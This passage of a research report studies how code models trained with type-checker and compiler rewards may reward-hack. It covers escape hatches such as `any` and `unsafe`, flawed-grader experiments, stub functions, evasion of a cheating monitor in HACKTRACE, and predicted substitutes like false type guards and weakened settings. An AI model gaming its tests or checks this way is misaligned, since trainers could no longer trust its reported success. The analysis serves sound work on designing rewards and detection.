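That is some evidence against the worry, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on worked translations that followed a set of rules, including one to use references instead of raw pointers where possible. These examples alone may have reduced the unsafe code. The reward also gives no credit for code that compiles but fails every test, so `unsafe` helps only when the translation passes at least one test.

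A different reward for the same task leaves more room for escape hatches. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, add a compiler score to a second score for correctness. The compiler score is

1 / (1 + N),

where N is the number of compiler errors. Going from ten errors to nine raises the score by less than 0.01, while removing the last error raises it from 0.5 to 1. If that error is an unsafe operation outside an `unsafe` block, wrapping it in one earns the whole half point. So does rewriting the code safely, which is usually harder.

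The correctness score uses tests where they exist. For code from larger projects that can't run on its own, it measures similarity to an existing Rust translation. Measuring similarity might discourage `unsafe` a little when that translation is safe, since unsafe code would usually look different, but it doesn't check what the program does.

### Models may learn some exploits very slowly

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the AI research group EleutherAI, gives a reason to doubt that models quickly learn every available trick. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with deliberately flawed graders, covering 26 kinds of flaw. Some flaws were trivial to exploit, such as accepting any program that contains a certain comment, and others were hard for the best open models of the time to exploit.

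The researchers measured exploitation by comparing each flawed grader's score with a secure grader's score. They trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for flaws. In one run, the gap between the two scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. That gap overstates the exploitation, because some of it came from genuine but faulty attempts that the flawed graders failed to catch.

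The result depends on the model family. The researchers next trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested the models on the other 13. When the prompt didn't mention exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5 percent. When the prompt asked for exploits, both succeeded about 35 percent of the time, so the models differed in how readily they used exploits rather than in their ability to use them.

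These results may not carry over to type checkers, because GRPO can reinforce only what a model writes during training. Tampering with a grader is unusual in ordinary code, but `any`, `Any` and `unsafe` are common in the code that models learn from. If a model tampers in 1 percent of its attempts and writes `any` in 20 percent, about 8 percent of groups of eight attempts will contain tampering and about 83 percent will contain `any`.

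A model can learn to write `any` more often without a general tendency to cheat, as long as it already writes `any` sometimes and gets a better score when it does. EleutherAI's finding is therefore more reassuring about obscure methods, such as a type guard that always returns `true`, than about ordinary escape hatches.

### What a decisive experiment would log

Testing whether checker feedback teaches models to use escape hatches requires training two copies of a model, one on tests alone and the other on tests plus a type checker, with everything else the same. Without the tests-only copy, a rise in the use of `any` couldn't be attributed to the checker, because reinforcement learning in general might cause it, for instance by making programs longer.

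Every task should have a known solution that passes the type check without an escape hatch, so that any use of `any` is known to be avoidable. Some tasks should be hard enough that the model rarely finds such a solution, because the GRPO calculation predicts the strongest effect on those tasks.

At regular intervals, the researchers would have both copies attempt a fixed set of problems outside the training set and record:

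- the number of each escape hatch per 100 lines and per 100 annotations, including missing annotations and settings comments
- how many passing programs would fail if a tool removed their suppression comments and replaced `any` with `unknown`, or `Any` with `object`
- the share of programs that pass tests the model never trained on
- the share of values that don't match their declared types when the program runs, which would reveal gaps that need no escape hatch

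During training, researchers would also record how many programs in each group passed and how many of those used an escape hatch. If the calculation is right, the use of `any` should increase most after the model trains on groups where only programs with `any` passed. An increase unrelated to those groups would need another explanation.

Researchers should measure escape-hatch use from the first few training steps. Measuring only at the end could miss a temporary rise, or make a habit learned early look like a late development. In Li and colleagues' compile-only run, the compile rate rose early and then fell. On Yao and colleagues' database tasks, the model learned to satisfy the static check before it learned to write correct queries.

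Several runs of each copy would show how much the counts vary by chance. This needn't be expensive for small models. Yao and colleagues did all their training on one server with eight GPUs and released their code and data, so someone could repeat their mypy experiment and count how often `Any` appears. The repeat should include tasks where the right type is difficult to write, because their short problems might show no increase even if harder ones would.

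If the use of escape hatches rose only in the copy trained with the type checker, the reward would be the likely cause. If it rose similarly in both copies, something else in the training would probably be the cause. If it changed in neither copy, even on the hard tasks, that would be good evidence that the calculation overstates the danger for models of that size.

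## How can the precision of a program's types be measured?

Most tools for measuring type precision count how much of a program has a dynamic type or no type. They differ in what they count, and several give a perfect score to code that contains the age bug. None of them can determine whether a precise type is correct. A more direct test would be to plant type errors in a program and count how many the type checker catches.

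### The precision order

In gradual typing theory, precision is an ordering of types rather than a numeric score. One type is more precise than another if replacing parts of it with the dynamic type (`any` in TypeScript) produces the other. So `number[]` is more precise than `any[]`, which is more precise than `any`. Function types follow the same rule, so `(a: number) => string` is more precise than `(a: any) => string`. If two programs differ only in their type annotations, one is more precise than the other when each of its annotations is at least as precise as the corresponding one and at least one is more precise.

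The order can't compare every pair of types. For example, neither `(a: number) => any` nor `(a: any) => number` is more precise than the other. The same is true of `number` and `string`, so replacing a correct type with a wrong one may not change a program's precision. Changing `any` to `unknown` counts as a gain in precision because `unknown` isn't the dynamic type.

A natural measure would be how far a program is from its most precise version that still type-checks. In *What is Decidable about Gradual Types?*, Migeed and Palsberg (2020) showed that this can be hard or impossible to work out, even in a tiny language with only numbers, Booleans, functions and a dynamic type. The examples below are rewritten in TypeScript's notation from the thesis version of that work, *Theory and Applications for Gradual Type Migration* (Mahmoud, 2023; the same person as Migeed).

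| Function | Types for the parameter that pass | Most precise |
|---|---|---|
| `f => f(f + 1)` | Only `any` | `any` |
| `f => f(f(true) + 1)` | Three | `(a: any) => number` |
| `x => x` | Infinitely many | No single best, but nothing improves on `number` |
| `x => x(x)` | Infinitely many | None, because every type can be made more precise |

Another of Mahmoud's examples has a bug in it. This version uses `nextAge`, which takes a number:

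```ts
const first = (x: any) => x;
const second = (y: any) => y;
nextAge(second(first("23")));   // accepted, gives "231"
```

If the only types available are `any`, `number` and `string`, three versions pass: the one above, one that changes `x` to `string`, and one that changes `y` to `number`. The checker rejects the version with both changes because it exposes the bug. The most precise versions that pass therefore each keep one `any`, which hides the bug. Searching for the most precise types that pass won't necessarily find the types a careful programmer would want.

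Migeed and Palsberg also worked out how costly it is to answer four questions about a program:

- Can its types be made more precise? This takes time proportional to at most the square of the program's size.
- Does it have a single most precise version? Their algorithm can take exponential time.
- Does it have finitely many versions that pass? This can also take exponential time.
- Does it have a version that can't be improved? This is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every program. Mahmoud gives a procedure that isn't guaranteed to finish.

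To answer the first question, the method replaces one dynamic type at a time with a slightly more precise type and runs the checker on each result. If no result passes, the gradual guarantee implies that no larger improvement can pass either. A similar test could check a model's output for avoidable `any`s. In TypeScript, it would have many more types to try, and a failed search would be weaker evidence that no improvement exists, because strict mode breaks the guarantee.

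Faster tools give up some precision. In *Migrating Gradual Types* (2018), Campora, Chen and colleagues built one whose running time grows linearly with program size and which takes only two to four times as long as an ordinary gradual type check. Mahmoud points out that its results can sometimes be made more precise. The tool can also find the fewest dynamic types needed to remove a type error, in effect using an escape hatch automatically and as little as possible.

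The most precise types aren't always the best ones. *Solver-based Gradual Type Migration* (2021) describes a tension between precise types, types that introduce no new run-time errors, and types that keep code compatible with unannotated code. Suppose a library function returns its argument unchanged, and the library itself calls it only with numbers. Annotating the parameter as `number` is precise, but another project that passes text to the function would then fail to type-check.

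### OpenTau's typedness score

In *Type Prediction With Program Decomposition and Fill-in-the-Type Training*, Cassano, Yee and colleagues (2023) tried to measure precision with a single number. They wanted a score that, unlike a pass rate, didn't reward `any` and, unlike exact match and TypeSim, didn't need human annotations to compare with.

Their "typedness" score gives each type a penalty:

| Type | Penalty |
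|---|---|
| `unknown` | 1.0 |
| `any`, a missing annotation, or `Function` | 0.5 |
| `undefined` or `null` | 0.2 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The score for a program with n types is the average penalty multiplied by 1000, so lower is better:

typedness = 1000 · (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Only the innermost types count, so `Array<any>` gets 0.5 for the `any` inside it. Here is a function with three types:

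```ts
function makeGreeter(name: any, greeting: string): Function { /* ... */ }
```

Its penalties are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which gives a score of 333. Changing `any` to `unknown` worsens the score to 500, although `unknown` is safer and the change is an improvement under the precision order. The paper says the score penalizes types that are trivial or cause type errors. `unknown` causes errors in code that uses a value without testing it first, which may explain its high penalty. The types `Object` and `{}` accept almost any value, but they aren't in the table, so they get the same perfect score as `number`.

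OpenTau splits a file into its nested functions and annotates the innermost ones first. It shows the model examples of how the program uses each function, and it takes the types of variables from the compiler. From several annotated versions of the file, it then picks the one with the fewest type errors, using typedness only to break ties. If one version returns `() => string`, another returns `Function`, and both pass, OpenTau picks the first. But it picks a version that uses `any` everywhere and has no errors over a precise version with one error.

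Cassano and colleagues removed the annotations from 744 TypeScript files and compared several ways of restoring them. They tested one version of SantaCoder with extra training on TypeScript in general and another with extra training on filling in types.

| Model's extra training | Method | Files that type check | Typedness of those files | Errors per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript in general | Whole file | 32.9% | 200.7 | 4.7 |
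| Filling in types | Whole file | 39.9% | 200.9 | 5.2 |
| Filling in types | OpenTau without usage examples | 36.8% | 168.4 | 3.7 |
| Filling in types | OpenTau | 47.4% | 154.6 | 3.3 |

The paper reports a gain of 14.5 percentage points, but that figure compares the first and last rows, which use different models. With the same model, OpenTau's gain is 7.5 points. Splitting up the file lowered the pass rate by about 3 points, and adding the usage examples then raised it by nearly 11.

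The improvement in typedness is harder to interpret, because it may come from writing down types that the compiler would have inferred anyway, which doesn't make a program more precise. The whole-file method left variable declarations without annotations, which the researchers describe as equivalent to treating them as `any`. OpenTau annotated them with the types the compiler had inferred. If these variables made up about 9 percent of all the types and the whole-file method received a penalty of 0.5 for each, they would account for the entire 46-point gap.

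The averages also cover only the files that passed, and those files differ from row to row. In a test on 50 files, the researchers switched off the step that cleans up the model's output. Only one file from the general TypeScript model passed, which was the worst result in the study, yet the model got a perfect typedness score of 0.0.

Giving the model four times as much of the file to read raised the whole-file pass rate from 23.9 to 39.9 percent, while typedness stayed at about 201. The extra passes apparently didn't come from vaguer types. Cassano and colleagues call their score a first step and hope to add measures based on Migeed and Palsberg's work.

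### What working tools count

Programmers use several tools to track how much of their code has types. Some examine only the annotations in the code, while others use the types that the type checker infers. Only the second kind can detect a dynamic type that nobody wrote in the source code.

The mypy documentation describes both kinds of report. The option `--any-exprs-report` counts the expressions whose type is `Any`, including values from libraries. It doesn't count an unchecked cast such as `cast(int, text)`, because mypy gives that expression the type `int`. A `type: ignore` comment on a faulty return doesn't affect the count either. The option `--linecoverage-report` lists the lines that belong to typed functions, presumably including functions whose annotations are all `Any`.

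mypy can also turn uses of `Any` into errors. `--disallow-any-explicit` forbids writing `Any` in annotations. `--disallow-any-expr` is much stricter and rejects every expression of type `Any`, but it makes an exception if the code immediately passes the value to `cast` or assigns it to a variable with an explicit type. By that rule, this version of the age bug still passes:

```python
def read_age(text: str) -> int:
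    age: int = json.loads(json.dumps(text))
    return age
```

The exception therefore covers the exact step where a dynamic value gets a definite but unchecked type. Like `--disallow-any-explicit`, this option isn't part of `--strict`.

The `no-explicit-any` rule in typescript-eslint, the add-on that lets the linter ESLint check TypeScript, reports each `any` written explicitly in the code. typescript-eslint's *Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript* warns that an `any` can still easily get in even with the compiler option `noImplicitAny` on. For example, `JSON.parse` returns `any`, and neither the rule nor the option reports it.

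A second group of rules, whose names begin with `no-unsafe`, uses the compiler's type information to follow `any` values through the program. According to typescript-eslint's *no-unsafe-assignment*, that rule can catch an `any` that comes from a library. It would report `const age: number = JSON.parse(data)`, the kind of step that mypy's option exempts. It allows assigning an `any` value to an `unknown` variable. But these rules miss `text as unknown as number` because it contains no `any`.

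A comment can turn off any of these rules for a line. The documentation for typescript-eslint's *no-explicit-any* recommends such comments for justified uses of `any`. A measure of precision that counts lint errors therefore has to count these comments too.

The tool type-coverage reports a percentage. In type-coverage's *A CLI tool to check type coverage for typescript code*, the formula is

coverage = identifiers whose type is not `any` / all identifiers.

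An identifier is a name in the code, such as a variable or function name. The tool gets each name's type from the compiler, so it detects a variable that became `any` without an annotation. It can still miss an unnamed value, as in the version of `readAge` that returns `JSON.parse(JSON.stringify(text))`.

The identifiers here are `readAge`, `text`, `JSON`, `parse` and `stringify`, and none of them has type `any`. The call to `parse` returns `any`, but that result isn't an identifier, so the function has 100 percent coverage by the formula.

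The tool's strict mode also counts `any[]`, `Promise<any>`, `Object` and `{}` as `any`. It marks non-null assertions as uncovered, along with type assertions that it can't confirm are safe, so it would catch `text as unknown as number`. It wouldn't catch `readAge` with an `@ts-ignore` comment, because the comment doesn't change any types. Programmers can also use type-coverage's own comments to exclude lines from the count.

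### Coverage of a library's public interface

Other tools count only the parts of a library that its users see. Pyright's `--verifytypes` option reports the share of a package's public names that have complete types. Pyrefly's *Bringing NumPy's type-completeness score to nearly 90%*, a post on the blog of a newer Python type checker, gives an example with two functions:

```python
def foo(a: int):
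    return None

def bar() -> int:
    return 1
```

The score is 50 percent because `foo` has no return annotation, even though a checker could easily infer the return type. So this measure can also count a known type as unknown.

The post describes how developers improved the score of NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. The score rose from 18 to 33 percent after they excluded NumPy's tests and problems caused by other packages. They then noticed that 98 percent of the methods and other members of NumPy's main array class had known types. One annotation in the class contained a misspelled type name. Correcting it raised the score for the whole library to over 80 percent, presumably because many functions use the class and had counted as incomplete only because of it. Adding types to a second class, which took far more work, raised the score to 88 percent.

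The same measure ignores names that developers mark as private, according to Python's *Testing and Ensuring Type Annotation Quality*. That is reasonable for a library's users, but marking a badly typed function as private can then improve the score.

Pyrefly now has its own coverage tool. Pyrefly's *What's type-coverage, and why should I care?* explains that the tool counts parameters, return values, class variables and constants, but not local variables inside functions. In its example, a library's stub file omits one function entirely and leaves one parameter of another without a type. Three of the five places that need a type have one, so coverage is 60 percent, but the ordinary type check reports no errors. The same source describes both Pyrefly's score and Pyright's as the share of code with annotations. `Any` is an annotation, so a library that used it everywhere might still score well.

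| Measure | What it counts | Sees inferred dynamic types? | Examples of what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTau's typedness | Types in annotations | No | `Object` and `{}` |
| mypy's `--any-exprs-report` | Expressions of type `Any` | Yes | Casts to a definite type; ignore comments |
| mypy's `--disallow-any-explicit` | Written `Any` | No | `Any` from libraries |
| mypy's `--disallow-any-expr` | Expressions of type `Any` | Yes, with exceptions | `Any` assigned to an annotated variable |
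| `no-explicit-any` | Written `any` | No | `any` from libraries |
| The `no-unsafe` rules | Uses of `any` values | Yes | Double assertions through `unknown` |
| type-coverage | Names whose type is not `any` | Yes, for names | Unnamed results; `@ts-ignore` |
| Pyright's `--verifytypes` | Public names with complete types | Only in the public interface | Private names; code inside functions |
| Pyrefly's coverage tool | Annotated parameters, returns, class variables and constants | No | Local variables |

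### Precise but wrong

All these measures can give a perfect score to an incorrect type. For example, LambdaNet predicted `string` for a parameter that had to be a function. That type gets the best possible typedness score, and no lint rule against `any` would flag it.

The type checker catches some wrong types, but only if someone runs it and the types conflict with other code it can read. Pyrefly's post on NumPy warns that completeness doesn't show whether types are correct. NumPy's types were nearly complete, but the post says its developers weren't running a type checker over their own code as part of their automatic checks.

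### Planting errors for the checker to find

Types are useful largely because they help a checker find mistakes, so one could test that directly. Suppose a correct program contains these lines:

```ts
function nextAge(age: number): number { return age + 1; }
nextAge(Number("23"));
```

A tester deletes the conversion, which leaves `nextAge("23")`. The checker reports the mistake if the parameter is a `number` and accepts it if the parameter is `any`. A full test would repeat this with many programs and many kinds of mistake:

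1. Start with a working program that has good tests, and add the model's annotations.
2. Make many copies, each with one planted type error, such as a missing conversion, a misspelled property or two swapped arguments.
3. Run each copy and keep only those that really go wrong.
4. Run the type checker on the remaining copies and count how many planted errors it reports.

The raw count needs two comparisons. A checker can find some errors without any annotations, and it will miss others even with excellent ones. If C is the number of errors caught, a fairer score would be

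(C with the model's types − C with no types) / (C with human types − C with no types).

Suppose there are 20 planted errors. The checker catches 6 without annotations, 16 with human annotations and 11 with the model's. The model then scores (11 − 6) / (16 − 6) = 0.5, because its annotations help the checker catch half as many additional errors as the human annotations do.

In a language with the gradual guarantee, this test is consistent with the precision order. A faulty program that passes with precise types also passes with vaguer ones, so more precise types never catch fewer planted errors. The test can also rank annotations that the order can't compare. It is harder to fool with suppression comments, because a comment that hides a real error also hides an error planted on the same line.

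A wrong type could still catch planted errors. If a parameter should take a function but its annotation says `string`, the checker will catch a planted call that passes a number, but it will also reject every correct call. The tester should therefore also add new correct calls and count how many the checker rejects. If a model wrote `any` everywhere, the checker would accept all the correct calls but catch few errors, while if the model guessed narrow types, the checker would tend to catch many errors but reject correct calls.

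The result depends on which errors the tester plants. Swapped arguments are easy to generate automatically, but the mistakes that programmers and models make may be subtler. Running the checker once for every planted error takes much longer than counting `any`s, so the test may suit an occasional evaluation better than a reward computed at every training step.

Earlier research has used parts of this design. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger's call `add(10, "bar")` is in effect a single planted error, and Wang and colleagues tested memory safety in a similar way by reintroducing 20 vulnerabilities.

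Studying real bugs avoids the problem of choosing artificial ones. For example, repeating the study of 40 Python bugs with a model's annotations instead of the researchers' would measure how useful the model's types are for finding real mistakes.

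## What happens when the reward penalises escape hatches?

A penalty can make escape hatches a losing strategy, but it often has to be large, and a large penalty also lowers the reward for programs that need dynamic types. No published training run seems to have penalised a model for using `any`, `Any`, suppression comments or `unsafe`, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, from rewards without such a penalty, and from penalties on other kinds of cheating.

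### Bans, charges and limits

The simplest design is a ban, where a program scores 1 if it passes the type check without escape hatches and 0 otherwise. A program that uses a type assertion therefore scores 0 whether the assertion is true or false. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ban enforced by a second model's judgement. During training, this model examined each submission that passed its tests, and submissions it classified as successful hacks got zero reward. Such a judge might distinguish a justified `any` from an unjustified one, but it would also make mistakes.

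A weighted penalty charges for each escape hatch instead:

r = pass − λ · t

Here pass is 1 or 0, t is the share of the program's types that are trivial, and λ is the size of the penalty.

For an agent that edits an existing project, a trainer can charge only for new escape hatches:

r = pass − λ · max(0, H after − H before)

If the reward penalises the net increase in a project's escape hatches, the agent is not penalised for the ones it inherited, but it can offset a new `any` by deleting an old function that contains one. Counting suppression comments is also flawed because one `@ts-nocheck` comment can hide hundreds of errors. It would be fairer to strip the suppression comments, run the checker again and penalise every error that appears.

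A joint reward also requires the program to pass tests. Tests rarely detect `Any`, so the trainer still needs one of the other rules to favour precise types.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an attempt with precise types passes the type check 40 percent of the time. An attempt that uses `any` for half of its types passes 95 percent of the time. With the weighted penalty, their average rewards are 0.40 and 0.95 − 0.5λ. Precise types pay better only if

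λ > (0.95 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 1.1.

At that level, a program that used `any` for every type would lose more than it could gain by passing. If the trainer penalises only the programs that pass, the threshold rises to about 1.16.

The threshold also depends on the task and on how sparingly the model uses `any`:

| Case | Precise attempts that pass | Attempts with `any` that pass | Trivial share | λ must exceed |
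|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | 80% | 95% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Example above | 40% | 95% | 50% | 1.1 |
| Harder task | 10% | 95% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Example above, with `any` only where the model is stuck | 40% | 70% | 10% | 3.0 |

In the last row, the model is penalised for very few trivial types, so a penalty of 1.2 would not stop it from using them. Careful programmers also use `any` sparingly, but a single `any` in the wrong place can hide a bug.

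These averages show which strategy gets a higher reward overall, but GRPO compares programs within a group, which can change the outcome. Suppose λ is 1.2 for the two groups of eight attempts from the earlier GRPO calculation, half the types are trivial in each program that passes using `any`, and no types are trivial in the programs that fail.

| Task | Precise passes | Passes using `any` | Failures | Advantage of precise passes | Advantage of `any` passes | Advantage of failures |
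|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 2 | 3 | 3 | +1.55 | 0.00 | −1.03 |
| Harder | 0 | 2 | 6 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |

On the easier task, the penalty stops training from reinforcing `any`. On the harder task, it makes no difference. Programs with `any` now score 0.4 instead of 1, but that is still the best score in the group, so GRPO's rescaling restores their full advantage. Reversing this would take a λ above 2, which would teach the model to prefer failing with precise types to passing with `any`.

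The same rescaling helps when the model passes reliably. If all eight attempts pass and only two have precise types, those two each get +1.73 even with a tiny penalty. A trainer could therefore use a small λ and discard any group in which no precise attempt passed. The model would learn nothing from those tasks, but it wouldn't learn to use `any` either.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) tested a weighted penalty on a different kind of cheating. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on coding problems with the reward R − λψ, where R is 1 if a program passes the visible tests, ψ is a monitor's score for cheating, from 0 to 1, and λ is the penalty's weight. Under this reward, honest solutions that also passed a hidden check made up 16 to 17 percent of attempts, compared with 3 to 6 percent under plain GRPO. But with λ at 1 and longer training, the rate of cheating was zero with one monitor and 50.9 percent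 with another.

### Programs that need dynamic types

A penalty of 1.2 can make the wrong type pay better than the right one:

```python
def next_age(person: dict[str, Any]) -> int:
    return person["age"] + 1
```

Suppose the dictionaries also hold text, in entries that vary from person to person, so `Any` is a reasonable type for the values. One of the two annotations contains `Any`, so t is 0.5 and this correct function scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the model writes `dict[str, int]` instead, the function scores 1, provided no call in the checked code passes a dictionary containing text.

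A program whose types all have to be dynamic can score at most −0.2. A program with precise types that fails the check gets 0, so the model scores higher by failing.

One remedy is to penalise only trivial types beyond those in a trusted solution, by replacing t with max(0, t − t_ref), where t_ref is the trusted solution's share of trivial types. `next_age` would then get the full reward. This matters because justified uses of `Any` are common. In the comparison of SALT and Aider, about half of SALT's bare `Any` annotations matched the developers' own. But the remedy requires a well-typed solution to every task, and type checkers are attractive as rewards partly because they don't need one.

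### The language-server reward

Zhang's reward for coding agents comes closest to including a safety term. It starts from a potential, a score for the current state of the project:

Φ = −w_D · D + w_S · S + w_A · A

D is the number of errors and warnings, S is safety, A is the agent's confidence that it has found the right piece of code, and the w's are weights. The reward for a step is γ times the value of Φ after the step, minus its value before the step, minus w_E if a tool call failed. The factor γ discounts later rewards and equals 1 in the examples.

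The safety score, S, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how ready a proposed edit is to be applied, not whether it is type-safe. The system previews edits, keeps them inside the project folder and checks for conflicts. In one example, S rises from 0 to 1 after a trial run of renaming a function. An edit that adds `# type: ignore` could presumably also score 1.

Zhang proposes this reward but reports no training run with it. The reward has no term for `Any` or suppression comments, though two other details would help against gaming. A fall in the error count earns credit only if both counts cover the same code, so an agent can't gain by checking fewer files. The system also records a fingerprint of the configuration, which would let a trainer detect weakened settings.

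A penalty on escape hatches that is meant to change the model's final behaviour belongs in the task reward, not in the potential, because a potential of this kind doesn't change which behaviour is best. If the task reward treats `Any` and a precise type alike, adding the number of escape hatches to the potential would still leave them equally good.

### C-to-Rust training without a penalty on `unsafe`

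Neither of the two C-to-Rust rewards penalises `unsafe`. Luo and colleagues use

r = 0.5 · r_exec + 0.5 · r_reason.

Here r_exec is the test-based score described earlier, with its −1 for failure, and r_reason is the rating of the model's reasoning.

The reduction of about 13 points in unsafe code that they report is an average over six comparisons per model, and five of those are with models that had no training for the task. The sixth is with a copy that had the same supervised training but no reinforcement learning, which isolates the effect of the reward. These are the numbers of translated functions that contained `unsafe`, worked out from the published percentages:

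| Model | 100 Huawei functions, before | After | 107 Linux functions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 11 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 10 | 19 | 29 | 26 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 7 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The number of translations containing `unsafe` fell in three cases and rose in three. Overall, it was 72 of 621 before reinforcement learning and 73 afterwards. The share of unsafe lines fell in five of the six cases, but rose from 2.1 to 5.7 percent for the larger Qwen model on Huawei's code.

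The lack of an overall change isn't very reassuring, because the training problems came from programming contests. On similar problems, the models already used `unsafe` in fewer than 1 percent of translations before reinforcement learning, so the reward had almost no `unsafe` to reinforce. Training on code from the Linux kernel would be a stronger test.

Feng and colleagues give equal weight to their correctness score and their compiler score, which is 1 / (1 + N) for N errors. After training, the share of unsafe lines fell from 1.0 to 0.3 percent, 1.3 to 0.5 percent and 2.4 to 1.1 percent on three of four benchmarks, and it stayed at zero on the fourth. The reward may not have caused the improvement, because the first measurements came before both supervised training and reinforcement learning. A model more than four times the size, without this training, had even less unsafe code on the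 same three benchmarks.

They also varied the weights of the two terms and tested the results on 145 functions:

| Weight on compiling | Weight on correctness | Translations that compile | Translations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 1 | 58.6% | 39.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 60.7% | 43.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 60.8% | 40.8% |

When the reward depended only on whether the code compiled, the model learned to write trivial functions, such as ones that only call `panic!`, which stops the program. A penalty on `unsafe` wouldn't have helped, because these functions contain no unsafe code. Adding the correctness score solved the problem. The exact weights mattered much less, since the other three versions differ by only about five correct functions.

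### What a model might write instead

Penalising one construct makes the substitutes that the penalty misses more attractive. Models have found such substitutes in other kinds of training. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), the task was to write a custom kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Some solutions called the standard routine and then used a custom kernel only to copy the result. Others used custom kernels to add zeros and multiply by ones. In *HACKTRACE*, the model learned to evade a penalty based on which words appeared in its code.

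With types, the easiest substitute may be a precise type that is wrong:

```ts
function readAge(text: number): number { return text; }
readAge(JSON.parse('"23"')) + 1;   // accepted, gives "231"
```

This version removes the error inside `readAge` by changing the parameter's type. The caller gets its value from `JSON.parse`, so the checker reports no error there either. A search for the word `any` also finds nothing.

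The table below separates observations from predictions. None of the observations comes from training with a penalty on escape hatches.

| Substitute | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precise but wrong type | `string` for a parameter that must be a function | Observed in LambdaNet's output without a penalty; predicted as a response to one |
| Very wide union | `readAge` declared to return `number \| string` | Predicted |
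| False type guard | A guard that always returns `true` | Predicted |
| Altered declaration file | A declaration that says a function returns a number when it returns text | Predicted |
| Deleted annotations | Leaving half of the types out | Observed in Llama-3-8B's output without a penalty; predicted as a response to one |
| Weakened configuration | Turning off `strict` | Predicted |
| `unsafe` moved into a library | Calling the operating system through a library with a safe interface | Observed in the picoc translation under a ban, with a person's approval |
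| Stub | A function that only stops the program | Observed in PtrTrans's output, where the prompt forbade `unsafe`, and in the compile-only training above |

Some substitutes for `any` work less well. If `readAge` returns `number | string`, the function type-checks, but the compiler rejects `readAge("23") + 1`. The model would have to change the caller too.

Other escape hatches are fairly easy to block. A trainer can count a missing annotation as a trivial type, which makes deleting annotations pointless. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes evaluating each patch in a separate environment, so that changes to the agent's own environment don't affect the grading. But a type checker's settings are often stored in project files, which a patch can change, so the trainer should restore the original settings and declaration files before running the checker, and reject new comments that change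 settings.

Wrong types and false type guards are harder to block because they look like ordinary code. Detecting them usually requires running the program.

### Blocking type errors during generation

Mündler and colleagues built a decoder for a large part of TypeScript that prevents type errors as the model writes. Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. The decoder searches for operations that turn a number into a string and finds `.toString()`. It allows that continuation but blocks `, 10)`, which would leave a number as the argument.

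The decoder cut compilation errors by 75.3 percent on HumanEval and 52.1 percent on MBPP, averaged over writing new code and translating it from Python. The median time per problem rose by 39.1 and 52.1 percent, respectively. The researchers regenerated only programs that had failed to compile, so programs that had already compiled by using `any` stayed unchanged.

The decoder's subset of TypeScript includes both `any` and type assertions, and the list of supported features gives `"hello" as any` as an example. When the decoder blocks a model's first choice, the model can therefore use an escape hatch instead. The study doesn't report how often this happened. It did remove one way to avoid type checking by requiring annotations on all function parameters and return values. The researchers also excluded six MBPP problems because their function signatures used `any` or arrays of `any`, types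 they considered too broad.

Some evidence suggests that the decoder usually led stronger models to working code. It got 26 more of Gemma 2 27B's newly written programs to compile, and 17 of those passed their tests. For Qwen2.5 32B, 21 more compiled and 15 of those passed. Passing tests rules out most empty or meaningless code, though a program that passes can still use `any`.

The decoder can also push a model into code it can't finish. In one example, CodeLlama 34B tried to sort a number, which TypeScript doesn't allow. The decoder steered it to `.toString` instead, and the model added one text operation after another without reaching the end of the program.

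Removing `any` and assertions from the subset would let the decoder stop the model from using them. This would avoid wasting attempts on programs that get no reward, but the model couldn't write code that needs a dynamic type.

### Checks that run the program

Where tests already exist, they are the easiest check to add. In the comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, running them took less than a tenth of training time. Where there are no tests, translation has an advantage because the original program can supply the right answers. Luo and colleagues had a model write five inputs for each C function in their training data and recorded what the original function returned. Five inputs can miss many errors, and the researchers had no tests for the Huawei and Linux functions.

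A trainer also needs to know whether the tests reach the code in question. Feng and colleagues checked this by deleting a function's body and running the project's tests. If the tests still pass, they don't distinguish the function from a stub.

Run-time type checks compare actual values with their declared types. They would catch the version of `read_age` that is declared to return an `int` but returns text, with a `type: ignore` comment suppressing the error, and many values that a false type guard lets through. They can't catch `Any`, because every value fits it. Adding these checks is fairly easy in Python, but in TypeScript a trainer would need another tool to generate them. The checks slow the program down and cover only values that the tests produce.

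The Rust equivalent is Miri, an interpreter that runs a program step by step and reports many kinds of undefined behaviour. It would reject the earlier function that reads a four-byte number from two bytes of text, but accept the literal translation of `add_years`, which uses `unsafe` correctly. Counting `unsafe` blocks can't distinguish the two.

Miri runs programs much more slowly than normal compiled code runs, and it checks only the paths that a test takes. It also can't run most C code, which limits its use for a program like Bun that depends on C libraries. A trainer could save computing time by running Miri only on translations that contain `unsafe` and have already passed their tests.

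A static penalty discourages `Any`, which run-time checks can't catch, while run-time checks can expose the wrong types that a model writes to avoid the penalty. If the model changes `next_age` to accept `dict[str, int]`, a run-time check that examines every entry would expose the mistake when a test passes in `{"age": 23, "name": "Ada"}`. A faster check that examines only the first entry would miss it.
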